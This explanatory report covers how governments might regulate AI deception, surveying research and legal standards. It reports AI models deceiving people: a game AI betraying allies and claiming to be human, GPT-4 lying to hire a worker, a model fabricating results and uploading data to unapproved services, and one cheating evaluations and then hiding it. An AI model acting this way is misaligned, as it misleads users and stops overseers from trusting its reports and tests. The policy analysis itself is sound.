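# Regulating AI Deception: Government Measures, Their Enforcement and the Case For and Against Acting Early

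## What AI deception is and what is known about its harms

AI deception occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system systematically produces false beliefs in others, in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The term covers a chatbot that reports work it never did, a poker program that bluffs, and a model that behaves well only while its makers are testing it. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, then train them further to give answers that people rate highly. Companies offer the models as chatbots and as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision.

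Governments have adopted or are discussing measures such as truthfulness standards, disclosure duties, mandatory tests and bans. Which measure fits depends on who deceives whom, and the evidence of harm varies greatly between situations.

### A definition that needs no intention

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) surveyed systems that had learned to mislead people. It defines a system as deceptive if the system regularly causes people to believe something false because it is pursuing a goal other than accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

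Traditional definitions of lying require a speaker who believes a statement is false and intends the listener to accept it. Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Park and colleagues wanted a definition that works whichever side is right, so they defined deception by a system's behaviour and the training that explains it. In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it when human reviewers, who watched from a single camera angle, approved. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be gripping the ball. The system was not aware of the reviewers, but it regularly gave them a false belief because the training rewarded approval rather than grasping.

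In an appendix, Park and colleagues also argue that some AI systems may well have beliefs and goals. They draw on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in producing behaviour, whatever the system is made of. Their definition of deception does not depend on this argument. A critic who thinks that a language model only plays roles, or only predicts the next word, can still ask whether its words leave people with true or false beliefs. This helps regulators, who can inspect outputs and training methods but not a machine's intentions.

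Park and colleagues' definition of deception is broad. Language models reproduce common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and Park and colleagues count this as deception because the model is pursuing imitation instead of accuracy. They acknowledge that some readers will object, and the objection has force. Nobody trains a language model on truth alone, so on a generous reading almost any recurrent error would qualify. Other researchers often do not formally define deception. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% gave no formal definition.

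### Where ordinary error ends

If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, the user may believe it, but the mistake serves no purpose, and the next one is as likely to point in some other direction. Park and colleagues distinguish such confabulations from deception. A shop's AI assistant would look more deceptive if, after training that rewarded completed sales, it kept misstating the refund deadline, always in the shop's favour. A mistake that isn't deceptive can still be a negligent falsehood, which is a statement that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

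Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whatever the facts, is harder to classify. Park and colleagues count it as deception. They describe tests from 2022 in which researchers gave models a short biography of a user followed by a political question, and the models tended to give the opinion that a person of that background would probably hold. Calling sycophancy deception seems right when the user has a fact wrong and the model confirms it. On a matter of opinion, it is less clear what false belief the model would create, unless the user takes the reply for an independent judgement.

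A bluff in a board game meets the definition. In Diplomacy, a game of alliances and conquest, a program that promises to support another player and then attacks has created a false belief in order to win. The other player has no grounds for complaint, because everyone accepted the rules. Behaviour can therefore meet the definition without being wrong.

A role that an AI plays at the user's request is usually not deception. Someone who asks a chatbot to speak as a ship's captain does not believe that a captain is typing. But a role can deceive people who did not ask for it. When the Alignment Research Center, a research group, tested OpenAI's GPT-4, the model needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It told a worker on a freelance site that it had a vision impairment. A human evaluator had given the model hints when it got stuck, but had not suggested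 the lie.

### Four relationships under one name

In public debate, "AI deception" can mean four things: a person using AI to deceive other people, a company misrepresenting the AI it sells, a model misleading its user, or a model misleading its developer or operator, for example by hiding its capabilities or aims. Researchers call the last of these scheming.

Park's definition covers a model that misleads a user or a developer. It covers only some of the ways people use AI to deceive. A chatbot instructed to persuade people of a falsehood qualifies, but a forged video does not, because it is a human lie made with a new tool. A company's false advertisement does not qualify either, since the AI has done nothing. Laws on AI deception cover all these cases anyway. To distinguish deception from ordinary error, courts can ask what a person or company knew, but for a model it is more useful to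 ask whether the falsehoods form a pattern and what outcome that pattern serves.

Some harms of AI deception have been measured, meaning that somebody has counted a loss or observed a change in what people believe. Others are projections of what a system might cause, based on what it can do.

### People who use AI to deceive others

Money lost to fraud is the most concrete harm on record. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public, first counted AI-related complaints separately in its 2025 figures. PPC Land reports that 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all 1,008,597 complaints and 4% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The average loss per AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average, probably because investment fraud makes up so much of the AI total. Investment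 scams account for $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. IC3 lists $8.6 billion in losses for investment fraud of every kind.

The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, which is plausible, since victims who never noticed the AI will not mention it. But the figures do not show that AI caused the losses. Fraudsters took billions of dollars in the same year with no recorded use of AI, and some of the $893 million would surely have been lost anyway.

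Experiments come closer to measuring deception itself. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The sizes of the two effects were not significantly different statistically. Standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, complied with the instructions just as readily and raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory.

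More encouragingly, belief fell below its starting level after the researchers told participants about the deception and had the model rebut its own false claims. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments also reduced the rise in belief to 4.6 points, while debunking worked about as well as before. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. Ethics required the researchers to correct the false beliefs immediately, so the studies cannot show how long those beliefs would have lasted.

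Two larger experiments from 2026 concern persuasion, which overlaps with deception but is a different thing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 text conversations. In the studies of political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after talking to an AI or a human. The AI moved them further than every group of humans did:

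| Human persuaders | AI's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In a separate study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

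The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote replies of almost 300 words within a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

None of this measures deception directly, since the AI was told to supply information, not to lie, and the outcome was agreement with a policy rather than belief in a falsehood. But the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Listeners therefore probably do not restrain a persuasive AI from saying false things.

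In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform to test whether a company would get the same results by quietly adjusting a chatbot that people already use. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic could come up naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

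Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Treated as votes on a proposal to pay $1,500 a month, those effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it is compatible with no effect. The 0.034 result, which is based on three questions, is barely statistically significant.

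The covert chatbot's effect was limited partly by how rarely it had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the effect was small even among people who received the message, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Compared with the control group, users of the covert chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

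The experiment involved deception, because users who took their assistant to be neutral were wrong. But the chatbot hid its purpose, and its arguments could all have been true. The result is good evidence against the fear that a hidden instruction can easily shift a population's politics. It is much weaker evidence about lies on matters that users raise themselves, such as a symptom or a contract, because the user's question gives the chatbot an opening that it lacked with basic income. Velez and colleagues also note that training a model to persuade might do more than an instruction, that participants knew they were in a study, and that even small effects could matter in a close election. Election tampering large enough to change a result remains a projection.

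### Companies that misdescribe their AI

Evidence on false claims by companies is much thinner, and the example that Park and colleagues document most fully dates from 2022. That year Meta published CICERO, a system that played Diplomacy against people at an expert level. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful", and one of them wrote that it would never intentionally backstab. They had trained it on selected truthful messages and trained it to send messages that matched its planned moves.

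However, Park and colleagues found deception in the game transcripts. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England protection there, and reported back to Germany once England believed it. The plan to betray England came before the promise, which rules out a change of mind. In another game CICERO went offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This reply was not a move in the game, and it gave the false impression that CICERO was human.

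This shows that Meta's description was wrong, but not that Meta lied. A developer that sincerely misjudges its own product has made an ordinary error, and the measured harm was some lost games. The example also involves a program built to play a game in 2022, so it doesn't indicate how often companies misdescribe general-purpose models now. The projected harm is that customers and regulators will rely on assurances that nobody outside the company can check. They already depend on developers for much of what they know about how models treat their users.

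### Models that mislead their users

Dataconomy (2025) reported that in September 2025 the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said ChatGPT still showed petty forms of deception, such as claiming to have done a great job on a website when it had not. Figures for this kind of behavior have since appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which accompanied its flagship model of July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the card shows that in about 0.25% (1 in 400) of coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's own staff, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. The rate was higher than for earlier models.

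Only part of that 0.25% is deception. OpenAI's examples include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, which is disobedience, and making up research results, which is deception on any definition. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to overeagerness to finish the task, which distinguishes it from ordinary error. A model that merely lost track of its work would sometimes report less than it had done. False reports that tend to claim the work is finished fit a system whose training rewarded apparent completion. The figure measures how often the behaviour occurred, not how much damage it caused, and it comes from one company's internal use.

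*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) gives a wider count. The researchers, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, looking for screenshots and links that showed AI systems misbehaving in real use. One language model screened out irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. A stronger model scored those from 0 to 9 and was told to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more. The number of incidents per month rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while the number of posts that passed the initial screening grew by a factor of 1.7. On a test set of 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than two human reviewers agreed with each other.

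The 698 incidents counted by Shaffer Shane and colleagues cover all "scheming-related" behaviour, which includes openly acting against instructions, and 516 of them had the lowest qualifying score, so the total is not a count of serious deceptions. In the highest-scoring incident, a coding agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used software library. This was manipulative and harmed a real person, but little of it was covert. Other incidents did include lies to users, and some led to the loss of important files, but none of the 698 was catastrophic.

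The number of reported incidents has kept growing. The centre's Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double the June number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). Eastern Eye (2026) put the total for 2026 at more than 1,600. The observatory believes it misses many cases, since somebody has to notice an incident and post about it on X, and most of the people who do are software developers. But without a count of the tasks agents perform, nobody can tell whether each task has become riskier or agents are simply performing more of them.

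The harms from AI flattery that Park and colleagues describe are projections. Users may settle into false beliefs, grow more polarised, or hand over too many decisions to AI systems that agree with them.

### Models that mislead their developers

Park and colleagues explain how an AI system could defeat a safety test by comparing it to Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests. They cite a precedent from a simulation of evolution, in which researchers tried to eliminate digital organisms that copied themselves too fast. The researchers tested how fast each organism replicated, but the organisms evolved to play dead during the test.

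Language models now do things that look similar, though less clear-cut. METR, an independent evaluation group, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a series of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a given rate of success. The Decoder reports that the model cheated at the highest rate METR had recorded for any publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in METR's test setup, extracted answers it was not supposed to see, and then tried to hide what it had done. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considers none of these values reliable.

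A model that exploits a bug in a test could have misunderstood what the testers wanted, but a misunderstanding makes it much harder to explain why the model would then cover up what it did. The measured harm is that the test result is no longer valid, which matters because developers and governments rely partly on such results to decide what to release. Tests designed to detect scheming can also be unreliable because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

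The evidence from outside tests has changed within a year. In September 2025, Zaremba said that OpenAI had seen no consequential scheming in its production traffic. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists deception and scheming among the behaviours in a run of 2026 incidents, including the July incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which AI models took unauthorised actions against real systems. Researchers worry most that a model will deceive its overseers until they can no longer control it. That harm is still a projection, but the smaller behaviours that would make it possible have been documented.

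### Which measures address which case

In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed that regulators treat AI systems capable of deception as high-risk or unacceptable, that lawmakers pass "bot-or-not" laws to help people distinguish AI systems from humans and AI outputs from human ones, and that governments fund research on detecting deception. More measures have been proposed since then.

| Measure | What it does | Cases it mainly addresses |
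|---|---|---|
| Standards of truthfulness | Set a level of accuracy that an AI system's statements must meet | Models that mislead users |
| Disclosure duties | Require notice that a person is dealing with AI, or that AI made the content | People who use AI to deceive; models that pass for human |
| Liability | Makes developers, or the deployers who offer their models to users, pay for harm | Models that mislead users; companies that misdescribe their AI |
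| Mandatory testing | Looks for deceptive behaviour before release | Models that mislead developers or users |
| Reporting duties | Require companies to disclose incidents and describe risks truthfully | Companies that misdescribe their AI; models that mislead developers |
| Shutdown powers and bans | Stop a system, or forbid a practice | Models that mislead developers; the worst deceptive products |

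The European Union already has a ban of this kind. Its AI Act, Starace and colleagues explain, prohibits systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but exempts research done before a product reaches the market. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits as a check on companies that secretly steer their users. Because covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes, an auditor who keeps sending the same prompts could detect the change. Neither the ban nor the audits would do much about fraudsters who run downloaded models at home, though their conduct is already a crime.

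## Legal standards for false or misleading AI statements

Suppose an adult with toothache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is safe to take in a day. The usual limit on the packet is 4 grams, but the chatbot answers 8, which can damage the liver. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on the legal test, which may concern the speaker's state of mind, the likely effect on the listener, the care the company took, or the statement itself.

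### Why law built on intent fits badly

Fraud and perjury both depend on what the speaker knew or believed. To prove fraud, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or did not care whether it was, meant the claimant to rely on it, and thereby caused a loss. A witness commits perjury by stating something important under oath that they do not believe.

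Neither offence fits the chatbot's answer about paracetamol. The chatbot took no oath, and nobody can say with confidence whether it believed anything about the dose. Neither the developer's engineers nor the deployer saw the answer.

Intent-based law still works when a person uses AI as a tool, because someone who has a model write fake investment pitches knows that they are fake. It is harder to apply when no human chose the words. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue in *Truthful AI* (2021) that the law can then reach people only indirectly, for failing to prevent a falsehood, and that a company can plausibly deny that it wanted the falsehood. Automation also removes a practical check on deception. A firm that wanted to mislead a million customers used to need employees, who risked personal liability and could go to the press, but with a language model it needs only computing power.

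### What the audience is likely to believe

US consumer law avoids much of this difficulty by looking at the audience. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. The FTC (1983) set out its test in a *Policy Statement on Deception*. The test has three elements:

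- **Likely to mislead.** A company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead consumers. The agency does not need to find an actual victim.
- **Reasonable consumers.** The agency considers how people acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the message. If the company targets a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the agency considers an ordinary member of that group.
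- **Material.** The point is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product. The agency presumes this for claims that significantly involve health or safety.

The seller's knowledge plays only a minor role. If a seller knew or should have known that a claim was false, the agency presumes that the claim was material.

A wrong dose is plainly material. The user's reliance also looks reasonable, even if the screen shows a general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes, because a precise figure makes a vague warning less convincing. Under the 1983 statement, fine print and stock disclaimers may not correct a misleading message.

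The harder question is whether Section 5 covers a claim like the chatbot's answer. The FTC developed its test for sellers, and the chatbot's owner does not sell paracetamol. The FTC (2016) restated the test in a policy on disguised advertising, which it limited to commercial speech. The agency would have a stronger case if the company had advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice, since frequent dosing errors would then make the advertisement misleading. Courts have given little guidance. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, reviewed the FTC's consumer-protection cases on AI and found none that appeared to have produced a decision on the merits.

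Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, also covers effects, but its thresholds are much higher. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons". The ban applies only if the system does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

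The word "purposefully" seems to reintroduce a requirement of intent, while "or the effect" suggests that intent is unnecessary. According to the Act's preamble, the provider need not have intended the harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 go further and apply the ban to manipulative techniques that a system learned in training without anyone planning them.

The paracetamol answer could easily cause significant harm, but the ban does not cover it because a single wrong number is not a technique. That would change if a pharmacy trained its chatbot to maximise sales and the chatbot then regularly overstated doses. The covert political chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested used a hidden technique with a clear objective, but it would probably fall outside the ban because its tiny effect on opinion would be hard to call significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) therefore covers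 the worst deceptive products but not most false statements.

### Whether the company took reasonable care

Courts could instead judge the people who build and use the system. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) points out that many areas of law already disregard what people were thinking. A careless driver is liable for failing to drive as a reasonable person would. In contract law, a party's intention is what a reasonable person would take it to be.

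Ayres and Balkin propose that when a rule requires intention, courts should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. When a rule requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program behaved reasonably. Stricter duties would still apply in full. For example, a company that uses AI to do the work of a fiduciary, an adviser who must put the client's interests first, would owe the highest standard of care, because replacing a person with a machine should not reduce anyone's duty.

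For false statements, they compare the language model to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. A journalist is supposed to research a claim before publishing it, but a model only generates text in response to a prompt. In the paracetamol case, a court would look at how the company chose its training data, whether it tested health answers and filtered out dangerous ones, and whether it fixed errors that people had reported. If checking doses against a standard drug reference would have caught the mistake cheaply, leaving that check out looks negligent. A warning would not excuse a poor design. But if the company had done everything reasonable and the error still slipped through, it would not be liable, however ill the user became. (What an injured user can recover is a matter for liability law.)

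Several companies may share responsibility. One may train the underlying model, another adapt it for medicine, and a third offer it to patients. Ayres and Balkin would give each company a duty that matches its role.

Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a similar rule for finance in December 2023. Their bill would have made a company strictly liable, without proof of a guilty state of mind, for some AI-related breaches of securities law unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

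The main objection comes from the First Amendment, the US constitution's guarantee of free speech. American law often protects speakers by requiring proof of a guilty mind. A public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required a subjective mental state for criminal threats too, partly to keep people from censoring themselves for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin answer that today's programs have no liberty to protect and do not censor themselves out of fear. They add that listeners' rights do not change the standard, because a listener's curiosity does not excuse a malicious libel.

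The answer about listeners is weaker, because the malice rule also benefits audiences, who hear true and useful things that a nervous publisher would have cut. A company that fears liability for careless errors can make its chatbot refuse all questions about medicines, and users lose the correct answers along with the wrong ones. How much this matters depends on how demanding "reasonable care" turns out to be.

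Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep intent as a legal test for some purposes. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing a goal and formed their own strategies. They propose a set of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, without making the system a legal person. This approach seems better suited to a model that cheats on a test and then hides the evidence than to a chatbot that gets a number wrong.

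### Whether the statement is a negligent falsehood

Evans and colleagues propose judging the statement itself, regardless of why the system made it or whether it harmed anyone. They argue that harm is hard to prove because someone has to trace the consequences far beyond the conversation, and some victims never realise that a falsehood misled them.

They do not propose to penalise every false statement. Their target is the negligent falsehood, which evaluators would identify in three steps:

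1. **Work out what the system claimed.** Evaluators split a statement into separate claims. If a claim is ambiguous, each reading counts in proportion to how likely listeners are to adopt it. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true of height but false of volume. On a scale from 0 for false to 1 for true, it would score 0.9 if nine listeners in ten took it to mean height.
2. **Decide whether the claim is unacceptably likely to be false.** Evaluators use everything known at the time of the evaluation, including evidence that emerged after the system spoke. How much doubt they accept depends on the subject and on how confident the system sounded.
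3. **Decide whether an AI system could have known.** Evaluators consider what information was available when the system made the claim. They can then put the same question to similar systems, or have a set of benchmark systems score the claim for accuracy. In the benchmark version, a claim is a negligent falsehood if the evaluators' score and the benchmark's score both fall below a set threshold.

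The standard is based on the abilities of AI systems in general at the time. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility by deploying a weak model. The standard rises as those systems improve.

The paracetamol answer fails at every step because its meaning is clear, any drug reference contradicts it, and other chatbots would say 4 grams. It would be a negligent falsehood even if the user read the packet and took nothing. A chatbot that repeated a dose recommended by every authority would be wrong but not negligent if later trials found the dose dangerous. If a chatbot hedged the paracetamol answer by saying it was unsure and telling the user to check the packet, the violation would be much less serious, or there would be none.

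Evaluators could rate a whole system by averaging its scores over many conversations, but many half-truths might then outweigh a serious lie. To prevent this, Evans and colleagues suggest raising each claim's shortfall in accuracy to a power. Ten half-truths that each score 0.5 have a total shortfall of 5, compared with 1 for an outright lie. Raising each shortfall to the fourth power reduces the half-truths' total to about 0.6 and leaves the lie at 1.

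The standard does not cover statements that are true but misleading. A chatbot could truthfully but dangerously tell a user that plenty of people have taken more than 4 grams in a day and felt fine. The FTC's test could cover that statement if a seller made it. Evans and colleagues accept this gap because a general rule against misleading people is hard to state precisely. They hope users will close it by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would call the answer misleading. A false reply would itself violate the standard, but this helps only users who are already suspicious. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model told to use only accurate arguments could still mislead people, though less effectively.

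### Truthfulness rather than honesty

Truthfulness means saying only what is true, while honesty means saying only what one believes. For people, the usual moral standard is honesty, and a sincere mistake doesn't count as a lie. Evans and colleagues think regulators should hold AI systems to truthfulness instead.

One practical reason is that an evaluator checking honesty has to find out what a system believes, and a developer who wanted a lying system could build one whose workings nobody can interpret. Large systems with many parts may not have a single set of beliefs at all. Evans and colleagues compare them to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be false, so that the company has arguably lied even though the spokesperson has not.

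A deeper problem is what they call strategic delusion. Suppose training rewards the pharmacy's chatbot for sales and penalises it whenever a lie detector finds that it has said something it does not believe. If recommending high doses sells more tablets, the chatbot can satisfy both demands by coming to believe that 8 grams is safe. It would then pass every test of honesty while giving customers a dangerous dose. A developer could even produce the false belief on purpose, and only in conversations where it would increase profits.

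A truthfulness standard has its own weakness, because evaluators need to understand a subject at least as well as the AI they are judging. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. That is no longer a safe assumption, and where AI is ahead, evaluators will need help from other AI systems or evidence about what the model itself believes. Evans and colleagues would keep honesty tests as part of certification for this kind of reason, but would not rely on them alone.

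### Certifiers, adjudicators and a duty to tell the truth

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution. Certification bodies would assess whether a system is reliably truthful before it is released. Adjudication bodies would rule on statements that somebody challenges after release. Either kind could be a new organisation, part of an existing regulator, a private company or a decentralised project like Wikipedia.

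| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Full access to the system, and proof that the company releases the same version | Records of what the system said and in what context |
| What it may miss | Failures that appear only with real users | Falsehoods that nobody reports |
| How it could go wrong | Blocking new designs that certifiers cannot evaluate | Censoring individual claims |

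Adjudicators could not investigate every complaint in depth. Evans and colleagues suggest using cheap software for the first check and expert panels or juries for the hardest cases. If the software is designed to predict what a panel would decide, a few careful, public rulings by panels could build trust in the software's many quick ones. Using chat records as evidence would create a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots things about their health that they might not want an adjudicator to read.

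A truthfulness standard would also rule out some useful falsehoods. It can easily allow fiction, since the system can say that it is telling a story. A personal assistant can protect its owner's secrets by always declining to answer questions about them. For undercover police work, Evans and colleagues would consider exceptions under a court order.

Participation could be voluntary, with companies displaying a certificate to attract customers, or compulsory within an app store, an industry or a whole country. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) argue for compulsion, through a general legal duty on providers to build models that tell the truth. They want open, democratic processes to shape how providers do so. They are concerned with what they call careless speech, meaning confident answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications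 or missing context, which could gradually degrade science, education and democratic debate. They examined European human rights law, the AI Act, the rules for online platforms and product liability law, and found only limited duties to tell the truth in particular sectors.

The two proposals overlap, but Evans and colleagues' proposal requires a body that can rule on individual statements, whereas Wachter and colleagues would give providers a duty that covers how they build the model. A body can rule quickly on an obvious error like the paracetamol dose. Careless speech is harder to address with rulings, because each answer may be nearly right and the damage builds up over millions of them.

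### The risk of an official judge of truth

The people who decide what is true may have other interests. Evans and colleagues themselves raise the comparison with the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint political allies to an adjudication body. Later judges might follow those allies' rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems the allies had approved, so the bias could outlast the appointments. Honest adjudicators could do similar damage by treating today's consensus as settled.

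Evans and colleagues' main safeguard is to let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A chatbot could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that nearly all scientists disagree. They would see it as a warning sign if a rule forbade an opinion no matter how carefully the system qualified it. They also want rulings to rest on outside evidence rather than precedent, and to stay open to revision. Having several bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but Evans and colleagues concede that it would also make it more likely that someone captures at least one. Decentralised bodies might also be harder to capture.

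These safeguards would work better against honest error than against a determined government, which could abolish them once it controlled the body. The rule on caveats also shifts the dispute to which claims need a caveat and what it should include, and someone still has to decide both.

Existing agencies face the same danger. In July 2026, the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warned AI companies that they may deceive consumers if they steer a system's output in ways consumers wouldn't reasonably expect, even to comply with a state law. A company might avoid this by disclosing its model's aims. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order in which President Trump told the agency to explain how Section 5 displaces state laws that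 require changes to "truthful outputs". The order named Colorado's AI Act as an example.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's opinion piece *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) likened the proposal to the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television advertisements for sugary foods during children's programmes. *The Washington Post* had mocked that plan as turning the agency into a "great national nanny", and Congress then curbed the agency. The AI proposal is milder than having a government body dictate what is true, because it makes an exception for companies that disclose their aims. But it assumes that some outputs are accurate until a company alters them, and every developer alters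 its model's outputs in training. Evans and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early language model, which gave users the answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. An agency therefore has to decide what is true before it can tell which changes suppress accuracy and which correct errors.

### Constitutional limits on punishing false speech

In the United States, a law against false statements must also comply with the First Amendment. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made this a crime even if the lie gained him nothing and hurt no one. The Supreme Court struck down the Act by six votes to three. Four of the six justices held that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection. They reasoned that the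 government can punish fraud, perjury and defamation because those falsehoods cause a recognised kind of harm. The other two applied a less demanding test but agreed that the Act was too broad. Congress responded in 2013 with a narrower law against lying about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

In 2024 California passed two laws to restrict election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates. One banned knowingly and maliciously distributing materially deceptive election content, and the other required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. That October the federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and in August 2025 he struck down both. The distribution ban violated the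 First Amendment because it could still reach satire and political opinion, even though it required proof of knowledge and malice. Its labelling rule for parody also raised the problem of compelled speech. The platform law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

A legal ban on negligent falsehoods would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than either the Stolen Valor Act or California's distribution law, because it would require neither harm nor intent. It would probably survive only if courts gave AI output less protection than human speech, which remains an open question. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, says the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models and not others. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's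 output was speech.

The argument in *Alvarez* may not transfer fully to chatbots. The four justices thought that the remedy for a false statement was a true one, and other people had exposed Alvarez's lie. A chatbot answers one person in private, where nobody else can correct it. Evans and colleagues add that a deceptive system could lie only to users who know little about a subject and tell experts the truth, so that the people best able to object would never see the lie.

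Narrower rules are more likely to survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. False commercial claims have little constitutional protection, which is why the FTC can police advertisements. The government could defend a rule confined to medicine doses by citing physical harm, which the Court found missing in *Alvarez*. A voluntary certificate of truthfulness would avoid most of the difficulty, because the government would be holding the company to a claim it chose to make about its product, rather than punishing the chatbot's false answers.

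## Duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI

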